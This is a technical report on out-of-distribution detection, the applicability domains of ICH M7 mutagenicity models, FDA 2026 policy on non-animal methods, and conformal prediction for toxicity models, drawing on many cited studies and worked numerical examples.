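The matrix gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little in the training data. A deviation of 3 adds 1 to the total if the feature's standard deviation is 3, but 36 if it is 0.5. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies the method to several layers of the network and combines the results.

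Mahalanobis distance can only detect differences that the network's features capture. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The training hadn't required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the dogs' features resembled those of cats and the AUROC was 0.537. A toxicity model that never had to distinguish two vector shells would have the same weakness.

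**Disagreement within an ensemble.** Developers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, as *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed, and measure how much they disagree:

*I*(*x*) = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each prediction)

*H* is entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. Suppose five of ten networks are certain that a compound is toxic and the other five are certain that it is safe. Their average prediction is an even split, each individual entropy is 0, and the disagreement is 1 bit. If all ten networks give 50%, the average is again an even split, but the disagreement is 0. The formula thus separates epistemic uncertainty from noise. (Semantic entropy, a method for language models, likewise looks for disagreement, but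 among several answers to one question.)

An ensemble can miss an unfamiliar input when its members make the same mistake, which is likely when they all learned from the same examples. Adding more data of the familiar kind can make detection worse. Li and colleagues tested a related method, which represents uncertainty about a network's last layer, on images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the uncertainty shrank and the method became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, although those images were as unfamiliar as before.

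### Generative models and the house numbers

All four detectors start from a classifier, which learns to tell known classes apart. A generative model learns what the inputs look like by estimating their probability density, *p*(*x*). Such a model seems suited to screening inputs by rejecting any with a low density.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with Glow, a generative model whose density can be calculated exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10 photographs and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, while images of house numbers from SVHN averaged 2.389. The model therefore assigned a higher likelihood, on average, to house numbers than to the kind of photographs it was trained on. Each image has 3,072 dimensions (32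 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image.

The histograms showed a shift across the whole SVHN set, not just in a few odd images. Two other types of generative model gave the same result, as did other pairs of datasets, including handwritten digits scored by a model trained on pictures of clothing. However, a model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 no such advantage.

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected a term in Glow's formula that accounts for how the model stretches and compresses space, but the effect persisted when they held that term constant. In a mathematical analysis, they attributed it to the average and variance of the two datasets and to the curvature of the model's density. With a bell curve, for example, if the training data spread widely around an average, new data that lie close to the same average get a higher density than the training data,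 even when they come from a different source.

Another explanation is that an input can have high density without being typical. In a standard bell-shaped distribution with 1,024 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 32 from it because there is far more volume at that distance. An input at the centre would therefore have the highest density and still be very unusual. One remedy is to flag inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density, but Li and colleagues point out that researchers can define "typical" in several ways and get very different detectors.

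They also argue that *p*(*x*) is the wrong quantity to estimate. Whether an input is OOD depends on the ratio of its probability under the unfamiliar source to its probability under the familiar one, and a model of familiar data estimates only the latter. In their example, familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2. A detector that uses the exact density of the familiar data has an AUROC of about 0.86, because it also flags familiar values far below 0. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the familiar data badly, but raises the AUROC towards 0.92, because the model's density then falls from left to right across the data.

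### What the learnability theorems rule out

Fang and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm could learn out-of-distribution detection from familiar data alone. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), defines the task as learnable if a single algorithm gets as close as desired to the best available detector as its training set grows, for any unfamiliar data within a specified range. Fang, Li and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this when the range includes every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data.

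Unfamiliar cases are hard to detect when some inputs look exactly the same whether they come from a familiar or an unfamiliar product. A detector should let these inputs pass if 1% of future cases are unfamiliar, but flag them if 90% are. The training data contain only familiar cases, so no amount of them can be used to estimate this proportion or determine which rule is better.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, the task of telling them apart is learnable for detectors built from standard fully connected networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so a guarantee that holds only as the data grow without limit is of little practical use.

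Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under narrower conditions, including for images whose content and style differ clearly from the familiar ones. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different situations need different designs. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) turned several of the negative results into positive ones by relaxing the definition of learnability, so that the number of training examples needed may differ from case to case. However, a developer might not know in advance how many examples are enough.

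The theorems also concern detectors that learn only from familiar inputs, and don't limit what people can find out by other means. For example, if an application form lists the product as a gene therapy, a rule can act on that field without a detector.

### The critique of 2025 and the replies

Li and colleagues went further than the theorems and called the use of classifiers trained only on familiar data to detect unfamiliar inputs "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". Confidence-based methods measure how unsure the network is about which known label fits, and feature-based methods measure how unusual the network's internal numbers are. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source, and when an input's source doesn't match what these measurements suggest, a better threshold or formula can't repair the detector.

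To estimate how much of the error is unavoidable, researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even with this advantage, and with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95, where 1 is perfect, on a difficult near-OOD test, in which the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. Across 14 networks, methods based on confidence missed an average of over 60% of unfamiliar images at a 5% false alarm rate.

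They found the same problem in text. A language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was right 96% of the time on familiar pairs. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detectors missed more than 95% of the examples from one new dataset and more than 92% from a second. Flagging 5% of all inputs at random would do about as well. The misses on the first dataset are less serious than they seem, because that dataset poses the same task with sentences from another source, and the model may have judged many of those examples correctly.

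A network trained with an extra class for "anything else" can still miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble its familiar classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as "anything else" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. Training a network to be unsure about a large set of outliers improved detection on most tests, but it also lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the network should have handled.

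Some poor scores in this field result from flaws in the tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), independent researcher Balachandran investigated a detector for scanned documents that had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than chance. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, although the network had been trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them. The detector therefore lost points for correctly classifying memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The paper also cites a 2023 study which found that some popular sets of "unfamiliar" images mostly showed familiar objects.

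Balachandran regards his findings as complementary to the critique. Better tests did not eliminate the gap between detectors with and without labelled outliers. In 19 corrected settings, a classifier that had labelled outliers could separate them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels came close to matching it. The network's responses contained the necessary information, but a detector without examples had no basis for selecting the relevant part.

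A newer benchmark, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, every configuration based on an ordinary classifier also accepted most of the unfamiliar ones. Variants of Mahalanobis distance did best on six of eight networks, but only by small margins. The critique therefore holds up well for near-OOD images. For inputs that clearly differ from the training data, the older detectors can still be useful, and Garov and Chaudhuri write that OOD detection "works reasonably well in practice".

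### How known outliers can inflate a score

Labelled outliers can reveal which features matter, so researchers often use some when building a detector. The 2018 version of the Mahalanobis method computes a distance at each layer of the network, then weights the layers. According to *Igeood* (2022), a small model learns these weights from a validation set of familiar and OOD examples. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on plant diseases, also uses known outliers to set the energy levels that its network learns to keep apart.

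When a developer tunes a detector on known outliers, the resulting score can be accurate for outliers of the same kind but misleading for others. Suppose a developer is choosing between two detectors for a toxicity model and uses peptides as the known outliers. Detector A has an AUROC of 0.95 on peptides and 0.60 on gene therapies, while detector B has 0.80 on both. The developer chooses A and reports 0.95, but A performs little better than chance on gene therapies, and B would have been the better choice for them.

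Li and colleagues observed this pattern in real data. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the features that worked best for one set of outliers made detection worse on others. Hein and colleagues avoided the problem by using the same settings for every test set, and noted that earlier work had not always done so. A fair test for a product type that does not exist yet would exclude at least one whole type of outlier from both training and tuning, and report the score on that type separately.

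The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that detectors trained on labelled outliers tend to outperform those trained without them, provided the data are complete and relevant. Such data are hard to get where failures are rare. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from their sound, where recordings of defective machines are scarce because the machines seldom break.

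### Detectors for the inputs of language models

*AP-OOD* develops a detector for language models and tests it on one that summarises news articles, a task similar to what FDA staff use Elsa for. The most striking recent figures come from a different task, detecting harmful prompts. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a detector called T3 from about 40,000 ordinary prompts and no harmful ones.

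T3 embeds each prompt with three models and, for each model, calculates four measures of how the prompt lies among its neighbours, such as how many harmless prompts have it within their immediate neighbourhood. A statistical model of these 12 numbers, fitted only to harmless prompts, then scores how unusual a new prompt is. T3 can therefore flag a prompt in an unusual position even near the centre of the data, where high density could make it look familiar.

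When set to detect 95% of unfamiliar inputs, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of familiar inputs on one benchmark of offensive language and 3.5% on another. The best competing method wrongly flagged 75.2% and 61.7%. That difference would determine whether the tool was usable. If 20 of 1,000 inputs were unfamiliar, both methods would catch 19, but staff would also have to check 34 familiar inputs at T3's 3.5% rate and 605 at the competing method's 61.7% rate.

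These results may be a weaker answer to the critique than they seem, because the test may have been easier than it appears. Ganguly and colleagues took the harmless examples from collections of instructions for AI assistants and the harmful ones from separate datasets, which in these two benchmarks consist of social media posts. A detector could score well partly by distinguishing posts from instructions. The difference in format is unlikely to explain all of the results, since they also report good results on several other kinds of text and far fewer false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

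T3 also assumes that harmful prompts must deviate from ordinary language. That is plausible for many attacks, which use strange wording to get around a model's safeguards. But a reviewer's question about a new AAV vector can be written in ordinary language, so its embedding may lie among those of hundreds of routine questions.

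## Mutagenicity models that can answer "out of domain"

For more than a decade, drug companies have used software that predicts whether an impurity in a medicine damages DNA and can return "out of domain" instead of a prediction. This question is much narrower than those reviewers put to Elsa. The program can return "out of domain" when the impurity contains a part that none of its reference compounds has. An expert then reviews the case. Without good evidence that the impurity is harmless, the company tests it in the laboratory or limits its amount as if it were harmful.

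### Impurities and the Ames test

Manufacturing leaves traces of starting materials and by-products in the finished drug. Some of these may be mutagenic, meaning they cause mutations in DNA, and could lead to cancer. In 2014 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree on technical standards, issued M7, a guideline on such impurities.

The usual laboratory check is the Ames test, which uses bacteria with a genetic defect that stops them making a nutrient they need. Staff expose the bacteria to the chemical on a plate with very little of that nutrient. If the chemical causes mutations, some of them reverse the defect, and the bacteria that carry them grow into visible colonies. The result is positive if clearly more colonies grow than on an untreated plate.

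Chemists often cannot collect enough of an impurity for this test, because it occurs only in traces or breaks down too quickly. If they know its structure, however, software can predict the result. According to *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* (2025), M7 was the first international guideline to formally endorse such predictions as an alternative to biological tests in assessing risks to human health. It sorts impurities into five classes:

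1. Known mutagens that cause cancer.
2. Known mutagens whose potential to cause cancer is unknown.
3. Impurities with a suspicious structure that the drug itself does not share, and no data on mutagenicity.
4. Impurities with a suspicious structure that also occurs in the drug or a related compound, which has tested negative.
5. Impurities with no suspicious structure, or with enough data to show that they are harmless in this respect.

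A company can treat class 4 and 5 impurities like ordinary impurities. It must either show in an Ames test that a class 3 impurity is not mutagenic or keep the impurity below the threshold of toxicological concern, which is 1.5 micrograms a day for lifelong treatment.

### Two models and their applicability domains

M7 calls for predictions from two (quantitative) structure–activity relationship, or (Q)SAR, models that work differently. An expert rule-based model contains a list of structural alerts, parts of molecules that chemists associate with DNA damage. A statistical model learns which structural features tend to go with a positive Ames result by training on a large set of compounds whose results are known.

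If neither model finds an alert, the company can conclude that the impurity is of no mutagenic concern and needs no further testing, as *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* (2020) explains. But a molecule may match no alert because chemists have studied similar molecules and found them harmless, or because nobody has studied similar molecules. A program that only searched for alerts would return "negative" in both cases.

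Developers define an applicability domain to tell these situations apart. M7 requires both models to follow the validation principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the third of which is a defined domain of applicability. The other four are a defined endpoint, an unambiguous algorithm, suitable measures of performance and, if possible, a mechanistic interpretation. OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) adds guidance and a checklist for regulators who assess models, predictions and results based on several predictions.

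One way to define a domain is by fragments. The program cuts the molecule into small groups of connected atoms and looks for each group in its reference compounds. If one is missing, the molecule is out of domain. Another way is by distance. The program lists the structural features of each molecule and calculates how many of them two molecules share, often with the Tanimoto similarity:

*T* = *c* / (*a* + *b* − *c*)

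Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of features in the two molecules, and *c* is the number they share. Molecules with 40 and 50 features that share 30 have a similarity of 30/60, or 0.5. If the developer requires a similarity of at least 0.6 to one or more training compounds, a molecule whose closest match scores 0.5 is out of domain.

The two methods can disagree. A large molecule with one unknown fragment may still closely resemble a training compound, while a new combination of familiar fragments may not resemble any training compound. Both methods are forms of OOD detection, but a fragment check gives an expert more information than an energy score does, because the program can highlight the atoms that caused the result.

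### One impurity and four possible results

Suppose a new tablet contains traces of impurity X, a leftover starting material that no laboratory has tested. If both models return a negative result within their domains, an expert briefly checks for alerts the models may have missed, and the company assigns X to class 5. If both return a positive result, X goes into class 3.

The models may also conflict, for example when the rule-based model finds an alert and the statistical model returns a negative result. Under M7, one alert puts X in class 3 unless an expert can refute it. The expert might show that the drug itself contains the same group and has tested negative in an Ames test, which would move X to class 4.

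An indeterminate result means that a compound lies within a model's domain but the evidence is mixed. In *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results*, Amberg, Andaya and colleagues (2018) describe an impurity with an epoxide (a reactive ring) shielded by bulky neighbouring groups. Most of the training compounds behind its indeterminate result had unshielded epoxides, so an expert could overrule that result.

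When a compound is out of domain, the model has no comparable compounds for the expert to inspect, so the expert has to look elsewhere, often for a close chemical relative that a laboratory has tested. For example, the impurity cyclohexyldiphenylphosphine was outside a statistical model's domain because of its phosphine group, and a rule-based model found no alert. Triphenylphosphine, a similar compound with the same group, had tested negative, so the impurity went into class 5. Another impurity reacted quickly with water to form aniline, which had also tested negative. The expert can also run another model with a different domain, or the company can add its own tested compounds to an existing model.

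A review can also reveal a hazard. In another case, a rule-based model found no alert, although it identified a feature that the impurity shared with a known mutagen, and a statistical model classified the impurity as out of domain. A second statistical model gave an indeterminate result but flagged the impurity's oxime group. The most closely related compounds with that group were mutagens, so the impurity went into class 3.

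If the expert finds no suitable relative and cannot explain why the unfamiliar part should be unreactive, Amberg and colleagues recommend an Ames test or control as a class 3 impurity. Anyone who wants to call X harmless therefore has to give a reason. Amberg and colleagues advise against treating every out-of-domain result as positive from the start, because this would add costs and delay medicines.

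### How often out-of-domain compounds are mutagens

Amberg and colleagues, who worked for drug companies, software makers and regulators including the FDA, also tested how likely a compound is to be mutagenic when a model returns an out-of-domain result. They asked companies to run the models on confidential compounds that already had Ames results, and to send the results without the structures. Developers usually build the models from public data, so most of the 15,886 compounds had not been used to build them. Overall, 17.25% of the compounds were mutagens. The table gives the share of mutagens for each combination of results.

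| Rule-based model | Statistical model positive | Statistical model negative | Statistical model indeterminate | Statistical model out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 59.7% of 1,253 | 37.5% of 499 | 50.6% of 516 | 36.2% of 296 |
| Indeterminate | 27.7% of 155 | 11.8% of 314 | 20.4% of 93 | 28.2% of 78 |
| Negative | 24.7% of 353 | 8.1% of 7,978 | 23.2% of 668 | 11.8% of 2,027 |
| Out of domain | no cases | no cases | no cases | 11.8% of 1,558 |

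Both models gave a definite answer for 63.5% of the compounds, which is their coverage in selective-prediction terms. About 25% of the compounds were out of domain for at least one model.

When the rule-based model was negative and the statistical model was out of domain, 11.8% of the compounds were mutagens, compared with 8.1% when both were negative. (The 11.8% comes from the paper's table; its discussion gives 11.3%.) Amberg and colleagues call these risks similar, but the first is about 46% higher, and with thousands of compounds in each group the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both are still below the overall average of 17.25%. Among compounds that the rule-based model called negative, 23.2% were mutagens when the statistical model's result was indeterminate.

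One possible reason for the low risk is that many of the out-of-domain compounds were related to new drugs with unusual but unreactive structures. If so, the low figure depends on the kinds of unfamiliar compounds in the companies' collections, and it may not apply to a compound whose unfamiliar part is reactive.

Some statistical programs calculate a probability of mutagenicity even for compounds they place out of domain, and this probability turned out to be useful. Among compounds without an alert from the rule-based model, 8.8% of the 1,415 with a probability below 0.2 were mutagens, compared with 17.1% of the 339 between 0.2 and 0.4. Amberg and colleagues suggest that a quick visual check by an expert may be enough for compounds in the group below 0.2.

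An "in domain" label did not guarantee a correct prediction either. The 8.1% among compounds with two negative results amounts to about 650 mutagens, nearly a quarter of all mutagens in the collection. Only about 420 were in the two groups where the statistical model was out of domain and the rule-based model had found no alert. A company that sent every out-of-domain case to an expert but accepted every pair of negatives would accept more mutagens than it sent for review. Not all of the roughly 650 are model errors, because Ames tests of the same compound can give different results, and 8.1% is in the range of the test's own reproducibility.

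The data have other weaknesses. Companies had generally tested impurities only when they fell into class 3, which may have biased the sample. The study also pooled results from programs that define their domains differently. Nobody could check for duplicates without the structures, although Amberg and colleagues expect few. ICH's *M7(R2) Q&As* (2022) nevertheless list the study among their references.

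### What expert review adds

In an analysis that Amberg and colleagues cite, 18% of the impurities in new drugs approved in 2016 and 2017 had an out-of-domain result. Applicants resolved 70% of these cases with expert knowledge and 6% with another model. They tested or controlled the impurity in 21% and did nothing further in 3%.

The FDA's drug center compared expert reviews with the combined results of its software for 519 impurities in 2016 and 2017. The two agreed 87% of the time. Experts changed 61% of the indeterminate results to negative and 11% to positive, and left 28% as they were. They changed only 2.1% of the negative results to positive. The comparison does not show how often the experts were right.

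*The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* (2020) reports a smaller exercise on 17 compounds with known Ames results, taken from a set chosen because the predictions were likely to be ambiguous. Two programs combined were right on 5, wrong on 9 and gave no definite result on 3, of which 2 were out of domain. After expert review, 11 were right, 5 wrong and 1 unresolved. The review helped, but the reviewers still classed two mutagens as negative, and 17 compounds are too few for a reliable error rate.

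Experts also have a lot of discretion. M7 does not set out a strategy for the review, and the organisers of a 2016 workshop in Tokyo said there was too little scientific consensus on the process, according to *Meeting report, ICH M7 relevant workshop*. One impurity in the study by Amberg and colleagues reacts with water to form hydrazoic acid, which shows evidence of mutagenicity. A cautious expert would put the impurity in class 3. But a related salt, sodium azide, did not cause cancer in a two-year animal study, so another expert could justify class 5.

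An FDA reviewer with doubts can send the case to the drug center's computational toxicology service, whose staff can rerun the predictions, search for more test data and do their own expert review. Typical reasons include unfamiliar software, an outdated version, or an unexplained conclusion that contradicts the models. In 2016 the service received 217 such requests covering 473 chemicals, 90% of them for generic drugs. The FDA's release on Elsa 4.0 lists no comparable specialist service or grounds for escalating a doubtful answer.

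### Domains differ between programs and versions

More than twenty (Q)SAR tools are available, and an impurity outside the domain of one can lie inside the domain of another. A second model can therefore add evidence, but having so many tools also lets companies select a convenient result. If a company tried five programs and reported only the one that covered the impurity, the FDA would not see the four out-of-domain results. In the published cases where a second model returned a negative result, experts also relied on tests of related compounds.

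The domain can vary within a program. Different strains of bacteria in the Ames test detect changes at different pairs of DNA bases, and some programs have a separate model for each kind of change. Fewer compounds have results for changes at AT pairs, so an impurity is more likely to be out of domain for the AT model. The prediction for GC pairs is often enough, but for hydrazines and some other groups of chemicals it can miss a mutagen that only the AT strains detect.

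Domains also change over time. Hasselgren, Bercu and colleagues note in *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions* that model developers typically release new versions every year, while a drug spends six to seven years in development. The prediction for an impurity may therefore change several times before the company applies for approval, and an impurity that was out of domain in the first year may be in domain by then. That is reassuring if the developers added relevant compounds, but less so if they only loosened the definition of the domain.

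A label alone does not show such differences. Achar (2024) writes that publications on computer models of toxicity rarely account for uncertainty systematically, and cites a warning that communicating it poorly can create false confidence. An applicability domain also does not guarantee any particular error rate, whereas conformal prediction aims to do so.

### The FDA's 2026 documents on non-animal methods

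M7 covers one well-studied kind of toxicity, and the FDA is now encouraging computer models and other alternatives to animal testing for many more. In March 2026 it published a draft guidance on validating "new approach methodologies", a term that covers cell cultures, organs on chips and computer simulations, among others, according to RTTNews' *FDA Releases Draft Guidance On Alternatives To Animal Testing In Drug Development* (2026). National Law Review lists four considerations in the draft:

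- the method's context of use;
- its relevance to human biology;
- its technical characterization, which concerns whether results are reliable and reproducible;
- its fitness for purpose, meaning whether it performs well enough for its regulatory role.

The FDA may consider a method that has not been formally validated, for example if it fills a data gap when traditional models are unavailable, according to RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives*. In that situation, the method may also have few similar cases to learn from. A sponsor could describe an applicability domain under technical characterization or fitness for purpose, but unlike practice under M7, none of the four considerations sets out what should happen when a case falls outside it.

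The direct final rule of September 2026 replaces terms such as "animal studies" with "nonclinical studies" in the FDA's regulations. According to the FDA (2026), it doesn't prohibit animal studies or change the standards of evidence. The comment period runs until 7 December 2026. In early December the FDA had not announced a withdrawal, so the rule was still due to take effect in February 2027. If the agency withdraws the rule, it will continue with a companion proposal under the ordinary procedure. In July, the House of Representatives passed the *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026), which would require the agency to publish a final rule on nonclinical testing methods.

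Together with the rule, the FDA launched a database of 25 examples of how developers have used non-animal methods. The agency cautions that an entry is not a general approval of the method, because the conclusion may depend on the product, the endpoint and the rest of the data. A model that the FDA accepted for one product could still be unsuitable for another.

### A gene therapy has no single structure to compare

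The September rule covers both conventional drugs and biological products, but M7 does not apply to biological products, and its approach would be hard to transfer to gene therapies. A program can cut a small molecule's structure into fragments and compare it with thousands of compounds that all have results from the same kind of test. A gene therapy consists of a vector's protein shell, the gene inside it and the DNA that controls where the gene is active. Its effects also depend on the dose, the route, the manufacturing process and the patient's immune system.

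A developer could calculate a similarity for each of these, but there is no equivalent of the Ames test to show which differences matter. Suppose a sponsor puts a new gene into an AAV shell that hundreds of adults have received, and gives the product to infants at ten times the usual dose. A program that compared only shells would place it well within its domain. A rule would catch it only if experts had decided beforehand that a new gene, a higher dose or younger patients count as novel.

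## Toxicity predictions with a statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction lets the developer of a toxicity model choose an error rate, such as 5%, before running the model on new compounds. For each compound, the method returns a set of labels, which can contain "toxic", "non-toxic", both or neither. On average, the true label is missing from at most 5% of these sets. This guarantee holds for any model, however poor, but only if new compounds resemble the ones the developer used to set up the method, and a novel therapy usually does not.

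### From a score to a set of labels

The developer first splits the compounds with known test results into two groups. They train the model on one, the proper training set, and use the other, the calibration set, to measure how far off the model's predictions tend to be on compounds it was not trained on.

A nonconformity score measures how badly a label fits a compound, according to the model. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the label. For a toxic compound, the toxic label scores 0.1 if the model gives it a 90% probability and 0.95 if the model gives it 5%. The developer calculates this score for the true label of every calibration compound and keeps one list for toxic compounds and another for non-toxic ones.

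For a new compound, the software tries each label in turn. It calculates the score *s* that the compound would have with that label and compares it with the scores on the matching list:

*p* = (number of calibration scores ≥ *s*, plus 1) / (*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of compounds on the list, and the extra 1 counts the new compound. A label enters the set if its *p*-value is larger than the chosen error rate.

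Suppose there are 99 calibration compounds in each class and the error rate is set at 5%. The model gives a new compound a 3% probability of being toxic, so the score for "toxic" is 0.97. Only one of the 99 toxic calibration compounds scores at least that high. The *p*-value is therefore 2/100, or 0.02, which is below 0.05, so the method rejects the label. For "non-toxic" the score is 0.03, and 59 of the 99 non-toxic compounds score at least that high, which gives a *p*-value of 0.60. The set contains only "non-toxic". If five toxic compounds had scored 0.97 or more, the *p*-value for "toxic" would have been 0.06, and the set would have contained both labels.

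### One label, two labels or none

A set with one label is a definite prediction, though it can be wrong. The method returns both labels when it cannot rule out either, and a reviewer can treat this result as an abstention and ask for a laboratory test. A set with both labels always counts as correct because it must contain the true label. A model that returned both labels for every compound would therefore have an error rate of zero but be useless, so researchers report the share of single-label sets alongside the error rate.

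An empty set means that both labels fit unusually badly. *Beyond Heuristics* (Jeliazkova, Kochev and colleagues, 2026) interprets it as a sign that the compound is unlike anything in the calibration set. This can be right. If a model is almost certain about nearly all familiar compounds, a new compound with probabilities of 60% and 40% fits neither list. But an unfamiliar compound does not always produce an empty set. Neural networks are often 99% confident about unfamiliar compounds, and the label they favour then has a score of 0.01. That label fits very well, so the set contains one label.

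Familiar compounds can also get empty sets. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of familiar compounds and the developer allows an error rate of 20%. The method will then make errors on roughly 20% of these compounds. An empty set counts as an error, and the model's own mistakes account for only about a quarter of the total, so most of the errors will be empty sets.

Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, counted empty sets for a model that predicts whether compounds enter the brain. When they calibrated it on familiar compounds, 2.3% of compounds with a new core structure got an empty set, compared with 2.6% in a control test without new structures. An empty set can signal novelty only if the score reflects distance from known compounds and if familiar compounds rarely get empty sets. *KnowTox*, a toxicity prediction tool,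 adjusts its scores using each compound's nearest neighbours, which improved its results on a company's in-house compounds.

### What the guarantee promises

In symbols, with an error rate of ε, the guarantee is:

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − ε

The guarantee requires the calibration compounds and the new compound to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. If there are 99 toxic calibration compounds and the new compound is also toxic, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The method rejects the true label only if that score is among the five highest, which has a 5% chance of happening.

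The guarantee does not depend on how good the model is, though a poor model produces more prediction sets with both labels. Researchers have therefore also applied conformal methods to language models that answer medical questions.

With separate lists, the guarantee holds separately for toxic and non-toxic compounds, but within each class it is an average over compounds and possible calibration sets. A developer has only one calibration set, so with 99 compounds on a list, the actual error rate for that class could easily be 3% or 7% instead of 5%.

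The guarantee also doesn't apply to each compound individually. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that a method that guaranteed this for numerical outcomes, whatever the data, would have to return intervals of infinite average length. The guarantee doesn't apply to each modality either. Suppose a model makes predictions for 1,000 compounds at an error rate of 10%, and 40 of the compounds are peptides. The 100 permitted errors could include all 40 peptides. A developer with enough peptides can give them their own calibration lists, and the guarantee then holds for peptides too.

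A new class of therapy breaks exchangeability. Suppose all 99 toxic calibration compounds are small molecules and the next product is a toxic peptide. The peptide is easy to tell apart from the other compounds, so the 100 are not exchangeable. The model has not learned what makes peptides toxic and may give this one a low probability of toxicity, so its score for "toxic" has far more than a 5% chance of being among the five highest. If it is, the method will return "non-toxic" alone, and the developer's documents will still state an error rate of 5%.

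### Promised and observed errors on newer data

Morger, Svensson and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters in *Assessing the calibration in toxicological in vitro models with conformal prediction*. They used Tox21, a public collection of about 10,000 chemicals and their results in up to 12 cell-based toxicity tests. The organisers of a prediction contest had released the data in three parts. Morger and colleagues trained models on the first part, promised an error rate of 20%, and tested the models on the last.

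| What the researchers did | Observed error rate | Single-label sets |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on held-out compounds from the first part | 17% | 77% |
| Tested on the last part | 31% | 72% |
| Added the middle part and retrained the models | 23% | 71% |
| Kept the models but calibrated on the middle part | 21% | 51% |
| Kept the models but calibrated on half of the last part | 18% | 50% |

On the last part, the error rate was about one and a half times the guaranteed rate, while the share of single-label sets hardly fell. A new calibration set of only about 250 compounds per test brought the error rate close to the guaranteed one, but about half of the predictions then gave no definite answer. Because the models themselves were unchanged, the method could meet the guarantee only by abstaining more often.

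The three parts were released one after another, but it is unclear whether the compounds in the last part are newer. The compounds in the three parts also came from different sources. Some of the excess error came from how the researchers combined several models, since combining them differently reduced it from 31% to 27%.

A second study, *Studying and mitigating the effects of data drifts on ML model performance* (Morger, Garcia de Lomana and colleagues, 2022), split its data more clearly by time. It used data on 12 proteins linked to toxicity and ordered the compounds by year of publication. The promised error rate was again 20%. The actual rate was 19% on held-out compounds from the early years and 44% on the newest compounds, published at least five years later. Calibrating on compounds from the years in between lowered the error rate on the newest compounds to 23–27%.

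Recalibration worked better when the new calibration compounds resembled the test compounds. For the estrogen receptor, the newest compounds had a median Tanimoto similarity of 0.42 to their closest match in the later calibration set and 0.29 in the earlier one. Recalibrating with the later set came closer to the guaranteed rate. Morger and colleagues caution that public data may exaggerate the problem, because a company often develops a series of related compounds over many years, whereas a publication tends to contain a whole series at once.

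They also applied models trained on public data to compounds from the chemical company BASF. When predicting the results of a test for genetic damage in mice, the models gave 94% of the newest compounds a single label. For compounds that had tested positive, that label was almost always "inactive", so the error rate for these compounds was about 100% instead of the expected 20%. Recalibrating the models on older BASF compounds lowered this rate to 12% but raised the error rate for harmless compounds to 39%.

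For liver toxicity, recalibration fully restored the guaranteed error rate. However, the share of prediction sets with a single label fell from 89% to 38%, and those single labels were right only about half the time. The guarantee can hold even when single-label predictions are this unreliable, because a set containing both labels always counts as correct.

### Results on molecular data in 2025 and 2026

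Later work has found the same problem in other models and data. According to *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025), conformal methods in drug discovery often degrade when the data shift.

Srivastava and Kassetty tested the effect of the calibration set by changing it while keeping the model and the test compounds the same. Their model predicted how readily compounds dissolve in fat, so the method returned a range of values instead of a set of labels. All test compounds had core structures that were absent from the training data. With familiar structures in the calibration set, 84.1% of the ranges contained the true value, below the guaranteed 90%. With new structures in the calibration set, 90.4% did. In their second task, predicting entry into the brain, the rate stayed above 90% with both calibration sets, so a difference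 in structure between calibration and test compounds does not always push the rate below the guaranteed level.

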